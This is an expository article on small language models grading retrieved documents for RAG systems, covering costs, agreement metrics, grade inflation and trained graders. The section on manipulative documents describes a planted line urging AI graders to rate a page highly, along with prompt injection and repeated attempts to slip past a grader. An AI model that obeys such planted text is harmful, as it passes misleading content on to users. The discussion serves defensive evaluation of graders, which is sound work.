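# How reliably small, cheap language models grade documents for larger models

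## How a cheap grader and a stronger writer divide the work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents on the subject of a question, and a language model composes its answer from them. This lets the model use information that its training data don't contain, such as recent news or a company's internal files. Search also returns documents that share a question's vocabulary without answering it, so many systems use a second language model, the grader, to read each document and give it a score or a pass/reject verdict. The writer, usually a larger model, then composes the answer from the documents that pass. It has only those documents and what it learned in training, so a weak grader can limit the quality of a strong writer's answer.

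### One question, twenty documents

Suppose someone asks how many hours a certain hearing aid runs on one charge. The search step returns the 20 documents closest to the question. Older search methods measure closeness by counting shared words. Vector search converts the question and every document into lists of numbers (embeddings). It then compares the question's list *v* with a document's list *w* by the cosine of the angle between them, (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way. The system can compute the documents' embeddings in advance, so it can search millions of pages quickly, but the search is crude because no model has read the question and the document together.

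The grader reads the question together with one document at a time and gives each document a relevance grade, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the exact answer). Suppose it grades 20 documents, the system keeps those with a 2 or a 3, and four qualify. The writer then receives a single prompt containing the question and those four documents. A reranker, a model that reorders search results by relevance, can do a similar job. However, a system that keeps the reranker's top four will pass them to the writer even when all 20 documents are useless, whereas a system that uses a grade threshold can pass none.

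The share of search results that should be discarded depends on the collection. In *Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG*, Jeong (2025) wrote 160 business questions and fetched the five closest news articles for each of them daily over 90 days. Llama-3.1-405B, a very large model, graded the resulting 45,000 pairs and rated 12.3% of them relevant. A news feed is a hard case because on some days it may contain no answer, but a writer working directly from these results would have received mostly irrelevant articles.

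### Why the grader is the cheap model

For each question, the grader runs 20 times and the writer runs once. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of small models as judges, gives the cost of a commercial judge as *C* = *N*(α*B*ᵢₙ + β*B*). *N* is the number of items to judge, *B*ᵢₙ is the length of each prompt and *B* is the length of each reply, both in tokens (word fragments), and α and β are the prices per input and output token.

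In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. At those prices, if each document takes 1,000 tokens, including the question and grading instructions, and each verdict takes 10, grading 20 documents costs about $0.002 with Luna and $0.042 with Sol. If Sol also writes the answer, reading 4,000 tokens and producing 500, the answer costs $0.013, so grading with Sol would cost about three times as much as writing the answer.

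The larger model writes the answer, even though a small one would cost less, because small models often fail to use the passages they are given. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models of five sizes, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), passages guaranteed to contain the answer. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, those under 7 billion still missed the answer 85 to 100% of the time. Most often, the reply ignored the passage.

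That result raises doubts about small graders too, since a grader also has to read a passage it has never seen. But choosing between "pass" and "reject" is easier than finding and stating an answer, so the result doesn't show that a model that writes badly from documents also grades them badly.

### Where the arrangement comes from

*Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) recounts that early question-answering systems fetched documents and had a neural "reader" extract the answer, while later designs built retrieval into the generating model itself. Rerankers came into the pipeline from search engines. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites a 2022 system by Michael Glass and colleagues, *Re2G: Retrieve, Rerank, Generate*, whose title lists the three steps in order.

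In 2023 researchers began using general language models to rerank search results and to stand in for the human assessors who label results when engineers compare search engines. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reported promising early experiments and gave reasons for and against the practice. Researchers did not fully agree about it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) cites both UMBRELA, an open-source copy of the relevance assessor behind Microsoft's Bing, and a paper titled *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. By 2024 five institutions, including Microsoft and University College London, were running a public challenge on the task, *LLMJudge* (2024).

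Builders of RAG systems then put the judge inside the pipeline. Corrective RAG, for example, can start a new search when the first results get poor grades. Individual mistakes matter more in this role. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels when a judge helps compare two search engines, but one wrong verdict inside a RAG system can remove the only document that held the answer.

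### Two meanings of "small"

Researchers mostly use "small model" to mean an open model, one that anybody can download and run, with up to about 14 billion parameters. Laddha and colleagues set their limit there and tested 16 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Google's more recent Gemma 4 12B also fits this definition and runs on laptops with at least 16GB of memory (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*). So do the E2B and E4B versions, which are made for phones, but the 26-billion and 31-billion versions are too large.

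Developers who rent their models tend to use "small model" to mean the cheapest tier of a commercial family, whose maker advertises the price but usually doesn't disclose the parameter count. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are examples. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification and for work alongside larger models (*Claude Haiku 5.5*). Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that it launched on October 7, 2026 at the same price as Luna for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what its predecessor cost. Willison also found that users can't switch off its reasoning, so they may pay for reasoning even when the verdict is one word.

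Google's models are harder to classify because the smallest in a range is not always cheap or weak. Doshi announced a "Lite" model in July in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026). Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November, sits below two larger models, but at $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens it costs fifteen times as much as Luna. It scores 51 on a general index of ability at its default setting, against 50 for the larger Argon, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026).

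The owner of a small open model can train it for grading and freeze the version. A small commercial model can change without notice, as Laddha and colleagues point out, and a pass mark tuned on the old version may then be too high or too low.

Even among open models, "small" covers a wide range. Laddha and colleagues had each judge decide in ten tokens whether a solution to a problem was correct. Llama-3.2-1B was right 43% of the time, and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, was right 90% of the time. Size didn't explain all of the difference, since Qwen3-1.7B reached 84% while Qwen2.5-7B, an older model four times larger, reached 77%. The judges were also given the reference answer, which a grader of search results doesn't have, so the 90% can't serve as an estimate of how well Phi-4 would grade documents.

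### Relevant, sound, or manipulative

A grader may have to judge whether a document is relevant to what the user asked, whether it is sound (its claims are accurate and it backs them up), and whether it was written to manipulate its reader.

In the hearing aid example, one of the 20 documents is a page where a seller claims that this exact model runs for 40 hours on one charge. The seller mentions no test, and the manufacturer's manual lists 24 hours. Lower down, the seller has added a line urging AI systems to rate the page highly. The page earns a 3 for relevance because it answers the exact question. It fails on soundness because the figure is wrong and unsupported, and on manipulation because of the added line.

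A grader told to judge only relevance would be right to pass this page. The fault would lie with the system's designer for treating a relevance grade as general approval. Either failure can also occur without the other, as when an honest author gets the battery life wrong or someone plants a line in an accurate manual.

Each question also requires different evidence. A grader can often judge relevance from the question and the document alone. Spotting that 40 hours is wrong takes outside knowledge or a second document. To detect manipulation, the grader has to examine a text whose author may have written it to influence the grader's judgment. There is no obvious reason to expect a small model to be equally good at all three, and a study of one can't replace a study of the others.

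### Counting the mistakes

A false pass is a useless or manipulated document that the grader lets through. A false rejection is a useful, harmless document that it throws out. Precision is the share of passed documents that deserved to pass:

precision = correct passes / (correct passes + false passes)

Recall is the share of good documents that got through:

recall = correct passes / (correct passes + false rejections)

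A grader can gain recall by giving up precision, or the reverse. In Jeong's test, Llama-3.2-1B had a recall of 93% but a precision of only 13% before any training for the task. It was passing nearly every pair, and passing all of them would have given a precision of 12.3%, because 12.3% of the pairs in the collection are relevant.

Raw agreement with a human judge, also known as accuracy, can mislead in a similar way. Here are invented grades for 100 documents, 20 for each of five questions:

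| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: useful** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Human: useless** | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Human and grader agree on 3 + 87 = 90 documents, or 90%. But the grader has lost seven of the ten useful documents, and half of what it passes is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance if both judges kept their overall rates of passing and rejecting but handed out verdicts at random. The chance of two passes is 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006, and the chance of two rejections is 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846, which makes 0.852 together. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

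κ = (0.90 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.32

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If a human rejects 90 of 100 documents, a grader that rejects all 100 agrees with the human on 90% of them, but its kappa is 0 and the writer has nothing to read. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two judges and graded scales such as 0 to 3.

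The same gap appears in Jeong's test, where Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 88% but rejecting every article would have scored 87.7%. The model's precision was 51% and its recall 76%, which works out to a kappa of about 0.55. Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 96% and a kappa of about 0.81, so the two models differ by much more than the eight points of accuracy suggest. However, Jeong's reference grades came from Llama-3.1-405B, so these numbers measure agreement with a larger model from the same family, and any mistake the whole family shares would count as correct.

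Precision and kappa also depend on the share of relevant documents in the search results. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B still missed 24% of relevant articles and passed 10% of irrelevant ones, but half the articles were relevant instead of an eighth. Its accuracy would fall to 83%, while its precision would rise to 88% and its kappa to about 0.66, even though the grader was no better or worse than before. A precision figure from one collection is therefore of little use for judging how a grader will do on another unless the share of relevant documents is also reported.

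Judges of answers face the same problem. One model in the study by Laddha and colleagues solved 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A judge that approved all of that model's solutions without reading them would have judged about 95% of them correctly.

### Ordinary documents and hostile ones

All of these measures describe a grader's average performance on a sample of documents, usually ones written without a grader in mind. Robustness is the grader's performance on documents written with a grader in mind. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a manipulated document gets the verdict its author wanted.

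A grader's average error rate doesn't show how well it holds up against an author who keeps trying. If a grader wrongly passes only 2% of useless documents, and someone submits 50 versions of a useless page, each with an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Learning what the grader rewards can raise the odds of each attempt, as can keyword stuffing (adding the words of a query to a page to make it look relevant) and prompt injection (text that a model follows as an instruction instead of reading as content). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the 64% only illustrates how fast a small average error can grow with repeated attempts.

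Studies also differ in what they mean by robustness. Laddha and colleagues report that their best judges' accuracy varied by no more than 0.55% across six "adversarial personas". The personas changed the judge's standing instructions, for example telling it to be strict or lenient, but left the text being judged unchanged. The result is useful to an operator deciding how to phrase the grader's instructions, but it doesn't show whether a hostile author, who can change only the document, could mislead the grader.

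## Grading relevance with prompted and trained small models

A developer can get a small model to grade relevance by giving it instructions or by training it on documents that someone has already graded. Instructions cost almost nothing and work immediately for any question. Training usually gives better grades, but the model also learns the mistakes of whoever graded the examples.

### From the prompt to a grade

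A typical prompt contains a grading scale, the user's question, one document and a request for a number. The system then searches the model's reply for that number and compares it with a pass mark, and every one of these steps can go wrong.

The scale usually has four grades, as in the human-graded test collections of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) tell the model to give a 3 to a passage that is devoted to the question and has the exact answer, a 2 to one whose answer is unclear or buried in other material, and a 1 to one that is related but has no answer. TREC counts only 2s and 3s as relevant, so a filter has to separate 1s from 2s, which is hard. If the question is how long hearing-aid batteries run, a page about battery care that never says should get a 1, even if it shares nearly every word with the question.

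In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters had a higher kappa with human judges when choosing between two labels than when choosing among four grades. But the models overrated fewer passages when the researchers asked for a grade from 0 to 3 and applied a pass mark themselves than when they asked the models to answer "relevant" or "non-relevant" directly. With only two options, the models seem to have labeled many merely related passages "relevant".

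A question may not contain enough information to grade by. Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, give the example of "Juno release date". On the web this refers to a 2007 film, but inside a company it could refer to a project called Juno or to emails from a colleague of that name. Adding a short definition of what would count as relevant can help. When Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 such definitions in *DIRAS*, its F1 score rose from 84.1 to 86.3. (F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here times 100.) Adding graded examples to the prompt is riskier. With a different prompt, taken from an earlier system called ARES, GPT-4 scored 53 without examples and between 4 and 29 with them, even though the researchers had balanced the relevant and irrelevant examples.

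Document length also affects the grade. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* used Gemini-2.5-Flash to shorten and expand passages while keeping their meaning. All four graders tended to give the shortened versions lower grades, and expansion raised the grades of passages that had started low. A one-line entry in a manual's specification table could therefore get a lower grade than a rambling page with the same information. However, some of the lower grades may have been correct, because shortening a passage can remove the detail that answered the question, and Gemini itself checked whether the meaning was preserved.

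Finally, the system has to find a grade in the model's reply. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues ran six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on 11,386 question–passage pairs from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning collection. Four models returned a readable grade every time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 96.5% of the time and Aya-Expanse-8B 95.8%. On a yes-or-no task in seven languages, Llama's rate fell to 87.8%.

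These failure rates compound because the grader runs once per document. If failures were independent, a 3.5% failure rate would give a 51% chance of at least one unreadable verdict among 20 documents, and a 12.2% rate would give 93%. The designer then has to choose between rejecting the document and perhaps losing the answer, passing it unexamined, or running the grader again. With an open model, the system can avoid this problem by reading the probability of each permitted answer instead of the text of the reply.

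### Grades that run too high

A readable grade can still be wrong, and small models mostly err upwards. The human assessors of the 2020 collection gave 68% of the passages a 0, and only 15% reached a 2. With the same passages and a prompt modelled on UMBRELA, the six models tested by Bernardelle and colleagues gave these grades:

| Grader | Graded 0 | Graded 3 | Graded 2 or 3 | Kappa with humans at a pass mark of 2 |
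|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 68% | 6% | 15% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 1% | 17% | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 10% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38% | 21% | 27% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 17% | 52% | 0.17 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 28% | 37% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23% | 27% | 53% | 0.18 |

Llama, Aya and Gemma would pass more than half of the passages they grade. The Qwen models are about the same size but have roughly twice the kappa, so a developer who picks a small grader by parameter count alone could choose a poor one. The pass rate isn't a reliable guide either. Qwen2.5-7B passed nearly the same share of passages as the humans did, but it agreed with them about individual passages no better than Qwen3.5-9B did, which passed far more.

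*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reports similar results for Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B on the 2019 and 2020 collections. When asked for a yes or no, the models overrated 19 to 45% of passages and underrated 2 to 11%. On a scale of 0 to 3, they overrated 45 to 67%. Irrelevant passages seldom got a 3 but often got a 1 or a 2. A filter that accepts only grades of 2 or higher will still reject a passage whose grade was inflated from 0 to 1, so the share of inflated grades overstates the damage to a filter.

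The models were also nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the token for its chosen grade. On the yes-or-no task, confidence averaged over 95% for both right and wrong verdicts. With four grades, Gemma's average on the 2019 collection was 98.7% for correct passes and 98.9% for false ones. This is a problem for any system that escalates only the cases where the small model is unsure.

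The models did better when they had to choose between two passages, provided that their choice was consistent. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, and in 24 to 45% of pairs a model's choice flipped with the order. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85 to 93% of cases. But the models frequently treated the two passages as equal, even when one was the best available and the other was irrelevant.

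Neither study included a larger model, so the inflated grades may not be specific to small models. The TREC grades have also been public for years. If the models saw some of them in training, their agreement with humans on new documents would be lower than these figures.

### Ranking search engines and filtering documents

Much of the optimism about cheap graders comes from studies that compare search engines, where the grades only have to put the engines in the right order. Researchers measure success at this by rank correlation. Kendall's tau takes every pair of engines and compares the number in the same order under both sets of grades (*C*) with the number in the opposite order (*D*):

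τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Spearman's ρ uses the gap *d* between an engine's two positions, for *n* engines:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Both are 1 when the orders match exactly.

Inflated grades can leave the ranking of engines unchanged. Suppose engines A and B each return five passages. A's deserve grades of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and B's deserve 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. A lenient grader adds one to every grade below 3. A's total rises from 8 to 12 and B's from 4 to 9, so A still ranks first and the rank correlation is perfect. But at a pass mark of 2, the grader passes seven of the ten passages, when only four deserve to pass.

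Farzi and Dietz prompt Llama-3-8B to grade a passage from 0 to 3 on four separate questions: how exactly it answers the query, whether it covers the query's whole subject, how much of it is devoted to the query, and whether it gives useful background. A fifth prompt turns the four grades into one. The idea is that a small model does better with one narrow question at a time. In the first LLMJudge challenge, in July 2024, this method had the highest Spearman correlation of all the entries, 0.992, ahead of some that used much larger models.

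Farzi and Dietz also report how the 8-billion model's grades compared with those of human judges, passage by passage:

| | Human 3 | Human 2 | Human 1 | Human 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 3** | 98 | 97 | 116 | 122 | 433 |
| **Model 2** | 243 | 596 | 682 | 692 | 2,213 |
| **Model 1** | 26 | 72 | 244 | 409 | 751 |
| **Model 0** | 10 | 43 | 191 | 771 | 1,015 |

Only 39% of the grades match. With a pass mark of 2, the model would pass 2,646 passages, of which 1,034 are useful, for a precision of 39%. It would reject only 151 of the 1,185 useful passages, for a recall of 87%. Its kappa would be about 0.27. Although this grader came first at ranking search engines, it would make a poor filter, because more than half of the passages it sent to the writer would be useless.

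A filter with a pass mark needs agreement on individual documents, and a rank correlation of 0.99 is very weak evidence of that. Readers should check whether a claim of "human-level" grading refers to rank correlation or to agreement on individual documents.

### What a larger model adds

Farzi and Dietz ran the same prompts on Llama-3.3-70B. On the challenge data, both models had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.952 when the engines were compared on their top ten results. The larger model did better on TREC's 2020 collection (0.927 against 0.871) and slightly worse on the 2019 one (0.856 against 0.871).

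The gap widened when the comparison covered all of the relevant passages instead of just the top ten. On the 2019 collection, the 8-billion model's Spearman correlation fell to 0.349, against 0.762 for the 70-billion model. The fifth prompt was part of the problem, since adding up the four grades and converting the total instead raised the small model's correlation to 0.671. Splitting the task also took over five times as long as a single UMBRELA prompt with Llama-3-8B. The correlations all concern the ranking of search engines, and Farzi and Dietz's passage-by-passage comparison covers only the 8-billion model, so the results don't show whether the 70-billion model would be a better filter.

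*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested models on a task closer to filtering. It used Wikipedia articles from the INEX search competitions of 2009 and 2010, in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. The models received the query, a longer description of what the user wanted and the whole article, and answered yes or no. The researchers tested them separately on the relevant articles and on irrelevant ones that search engines had ranked in the top 100, the kind of irrelevant document a RAG grader is most likely to receive.

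| | Relevant articles accepted, 2009 / 2010 | Irrelevant top-100 articles rejected, 2009 / 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% / 94% | 30% / 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% / 72% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% / 64% | 81% / 83% |

If the 2009 rates held for the hearing-aid search, with four useful documents among 20, Llama would pass three or four of the useful documents and about 11 of the 16 useless ones, so the writer would get most of the 20. GPT-4.1-mini would pass about four useless documents but only two or three of the useful ones. Its precision would be about 40%, compared with 24% for Llama.

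Some of this difference may come from how strictly the models grade. Llama's verdict depended on whether a probability passed 0.5, and an operator could raise that cut-off. Saha and colleagues report results only for 0.5, so it isn't clear how closely Llama could match the other models. They describe the GPT models as much larger, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, and both come from its cheap tier.

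Llama's false passes had little to do with shared vocabulary. The correlation between its probabilities and a standard word-matching score was 0.26 in 2009 and 0.28 in 2010. Saha and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of nine models by Alaofi and colleagues on how query words sway models' grades.

A model could also correctly judge an article relevant without finding the relevant text. When asked to extract that text from articles that human assessors had marked as relevant, Llama copied out more than half of the article in 81% of the 2009 cases. Only 52% of the text it selected overlapped with what the assessors had highlighted. GPT-4.1-mini, with the same six examples in its prompt, reached 58%. Precision tended to fall when the relevant part was a small fraction of a long article.

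The clearest gain from size is in Jeong's news test, where the Llama models' precision rose from 13% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 3 billion, 51% at 8 billion and 83% at 70 billion. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 72% and a recall of 71%. But the reference labels came from Llama-3.1-405B, so the test may favour the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is the most similar to it.

None of these three comparisons tests a cheap commercial model against a larger one from the same family. The commercial models they include, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, are also more than a year older than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and there is no good reason to assume that the newer models are equally strict. A developer who wants to use Luna as a grader would have to test it, ideally on a few hundred documents that people have graded.

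### Training a small grader

A weak stated grade doesn't always mean that the model has failed to register relevance. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Bernardelle and colleagues took the list *h* at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to predict the human grade from a weighted sum of those numbers. For a yes-or-no verdict, the classifier estimates the probability of relevance as

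*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The human assessors at TREC had supplied the labels, and the researchers tested each probe on questions that it hadn't seen in training.

For the three most lenient models, the probe agreed with humans better than the model's own answer did. At a pass mark of 2, Llama's kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.25, Aya's from 0.17 to 0.24 and Gemma's from 0.18 to 0.24. These models contained some of the information needed for a better grade, but their answers did not reflect it. But the probes did worse than the stated grades of all three Qwen models at that pass mark. Switching from Llama to Qwen3.5-9B, which had a kappa of 0.38, would have improved agreement far more than training a probe on Llama.

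Jeong trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 36,000 of the 45,000 question–article pairs and tested it on the other 9,000. Llama-3.1-405B had labelled both parts. Jeong tried three approaches:

| Training method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 13% | 92% |
| Retrain the whole model, which still answers in words | 17% | 27% |
| Add a yes/no output layer and train only that layer | 14% | 49% |
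| Add the layer and retrain everything | 78% | 67% |

Training only the new layer resembles the probes of Bernardelle and colleagues, but it produced agreement barely above chance, with a kappa that works out to about 0.04. The smaller model may not form a usable relevance signal by itself, or the signal may be in an earlier layer than the final one, which Jeong used.

Retraining the whole model along with the new layer gives a kappa of about 0.68. On the same test pairs, kappa was about 0.56 for the prompted 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Jeong describes the retrained model's precision as comparable to that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which is fair (78% against 82% on the test set). But the retrained model's recall was 67%, against 83% for the larger model, so it would miss about a third of the relevant articles.

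This result may overstate the small model's accuracy, for two reasons. First, Llama-405B made both the training labels and the test labels, so the student got credit for copying its teacher's mistakes. If Llama-405B tends to pass articles that mention the right industry but don't answer the question, a student that has learned to do the same will look accurate. Second, Jeong describes a split that gave the training and test sets the same proportion of relevant pairs, but doesn't mention keeping all of a question's pairs in one set. With 160 questions and 45,000 pairs, an ordinary random split would put every question in both sets. The test would then measure how well the grader does on questions it had seen in training, which is fine for a company that monitors the same 160 topics every day but not for a system that takes new questions from users.

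Ni and colleagues avoided both problems. GPT-4 made the training labels, but people made the test labels: two annotators graded passages from companies' climate reports, and a subject expert settled their disagreements. No question or report appeared in both training and testing. They claim "GPT-4-level performance", which is accurate for ranking passages, where their best student, Llama-3-8B, scored 89.2 and GPT-4 scored 88.5. But on pass/reject verdicts, the student had an F1 of 82.1, against 86.3 for GPT-4 and 45.3 for GPT-3.5.

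GPT-4 also drafted the definitions of relevance that the human annotators followed. A domain expert thought the definitions showed a good understanding of the field. But because the annotators relied on GPT-4's definition of what was relevant to each question, the test could favour GPT-4 and any model trained on its labels.

The choice of model also mattered here. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-7B had the same training but never got above an F1 of 73. Training the students to write out their reasons before the verdict usually made them less accurate (Llama's F1 was 76.6 with reasons), even though graders that skip the reasons cost less to run. The trained Llama's probabilities were informative, scoring 91.4 on a combined measure of how well confidence matched correctness, about the same as GPT-4's 91.1. Training may therefore be able to fix the overconfidence of prompted small models.

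Huang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a grader for searches of a company's emails, chats and files, where privacy rules often prevent people from reading real queries. They started with 1,500 internal documents and had a large model write plausible queries for them. A word-matching search found documents that looked similar but might not answer the query, and GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 4. The researchers trained Phi-3.5 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on these grades and several public datasets. Trained people graded the 923 pairs of queries and documents used for testing.

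The small model agreed with the human graders at least as well as GPT-4o did, at about a nineteenth of the cost. It learned partly from GPT-4o, but also from about 4,000 human-labeled examples in the public data, which may explain how it could do better than GPT-4o.

Both of the study's measures of agreement concern order, though. One is nDCG over the full list of results for a query. The other checks, for every pair of documents for the same query, whether the model and the human agree on which is more relevant or that the two are tied. If the model graded every document one point too high, neither score would change as long as no grade hit the top of the scale. The results are therefore good evidence for using the model as a reranker that keeps the best four documents, but much weaker evidence for using it as a filter that passes everything above a fixed grade. Huang and colleagues built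 the model to evaluate search engines offline, not to filter.

### A separate classifier for each question

All of these graders apply one general idea of relevance to every question. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate small classifier for each question, using the judgments of the one person who had assessed that question. They wanted to solve an old problem with test collections. Assessors grade only the documents that the original search engines found, so when a newer engine finds others, nobody knows whether those are relevant.

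The researchers started from monoT5, a reranker with about 220 million parameters, and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the model's original weights *W* alone and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

One copy of monoT5 can then serve every question, with a different *B* and *A* for each. The researchers let each classifier overfit because it only has to imitate one person on one question. They also weighted errors on relevant documents more heavily, because those documents are scarce.

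They first checked that the idea worked with plenty of data, using 47 questions from TREC's Robust04 collection with an average of 1,533 judged documents each. The fully retrained classifiers averaged an F1 above 0.88, and the LoRA versions lost a little precision. They then cut the training data to between 64 and 256 judgments per question and found only small gains beyond 128.

The comparison with prompted models used all the questions in TREC's 2020 collection and two published prompts (UMBRELA's and one by Arabzadeh and Clarke), each with and without eight graded examples, so every prompted model was tested in four ways. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat anything below 0.67 as unreliable.

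| Grader | Parameters | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 billion | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 229 billion | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| monoT5 classifiers (64 to 256 judgments) | 0.2 billion | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

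Gienapp and colleagues conclude that no clear pattern favours larger models or those that reason before answering. This is clearly true of the four large models, since the smallest did best. It is less convincing for small models, because Ministral-3, the only prompted model here with 14 billion parameters or fewer, had the lowest average and the widest spread. The prompt mattered as much as size. Without examples, Ministral scored 0.49 to GPT-4o's 0.40 on Arabzadeh and Clarke's prompt, but 0.33 to GPT-4o's 0.54 on UMBRELA's. Adding examples to Arabzadeh and Clarke's prompt cut Ministral's alpha to 0.32. A small model may be able to match a large one, but its operator first has to find the right prompt by testing against human-graded documents.

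The prompted models, including the large ones, labeled far more documents relevant than the assessors did. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that relevance grading may be more a matter of calibration than reasoning, meaning that the models can roughly order documents but draw the line for relevance in the wrong place. That would explain why a tiny classifier did so well, because it learned from examples where one particular assessor drew the line, which a general prompt doesn't specify.

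It also means the comparison was uneven. The classifiers had at least 64 human judgments on the question they were grading, while the prompted models had at most eight. The largest training sets may also be a problem. The 2020 collection has 11,386 judgments for 54 questions, or about 211 each, so 256 training examples would use up every judgment available for many questions. The alpha of 0.81 from 64 examples is the safer figure, and still far above any prompted model's.

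The study's baseline shows that a grader can rank search engines fairly well even if it grades single documents badly. The baseline counted every document outside the initial human judgments as irrelevant. Its grades had an alpha of −0.34, worse than chance. But when the researchers used those grades to rank the search engines by the precision of their top 50 results, the ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the one from human grades. The prompted models reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the same measure, and the classifiers 0.98 to 0.99.

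So the classifiers' agreement on single documents is high enough for a filter, but a RAG system can rarely use them because nobody has judged 64 documents for a question that a user has just typed. Gienapp and colleagues also rule out building their classifiers into any search system, because the system would then have trained on the judgments used to score it, making the score meaningless.

That objection applies to public test collections, but a company could still train classifiers on its own questions. The approach could suit standing questions such as Jeong's 160 business topics, where new articles are graded against the same questions every day. At 64 judgments per question, people would have to grade 10,240 articles before the system started. Precision might also be lower than in the comparison above, since monoT5 had learned to rank on the same web passages that make up the 2020 collection.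 On Robust04, which consists mostly of news articles, the classifiers with reduced training data averaged only 70 to 75% precision.

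## Grading quality: support for claims, accuracy and evidence

Quality is harder to grade than relevance because the evidence is often outside the document. To catch a seller's false claim that a hearing aid runs for 40 hours, the grader needs the manufacturer's manual, a verified reference answer, or information about that hearing aid from its training data.

Small models store fewer facts than large ones, so they are weakest when they must grade from memory. Given the manual along with the seller's page, a small model would only have to detect that 40 and 24 differ. Studies of quality grading reach very different conclusions about small models, and much of the difference comes from what the studies gave the judge for comparison.

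### What the judge can see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three commercial models to judge the same claims with and without the source document. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have marked whether a document supports each claim. The measure was balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (share of faulty claims flagged + share of sound claims left alone) / 2

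The judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795 with the source document and between 0.565 and 0.587 without it. Access to the source raised scores by about 20 points, while judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more scored within about two points of each other. Part of the 20-point gap is unavoidable, because a claim can be true without appearing in the document, and a judge can't tell whether it appears there from general knowledge. The comparison included no small open model.

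In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and a RAG system replied that its passages didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply approved it all three times, presumably because it sounded careful. When the judge was also given the passages, it found a price range per square foot in one of them and flagged the reply.

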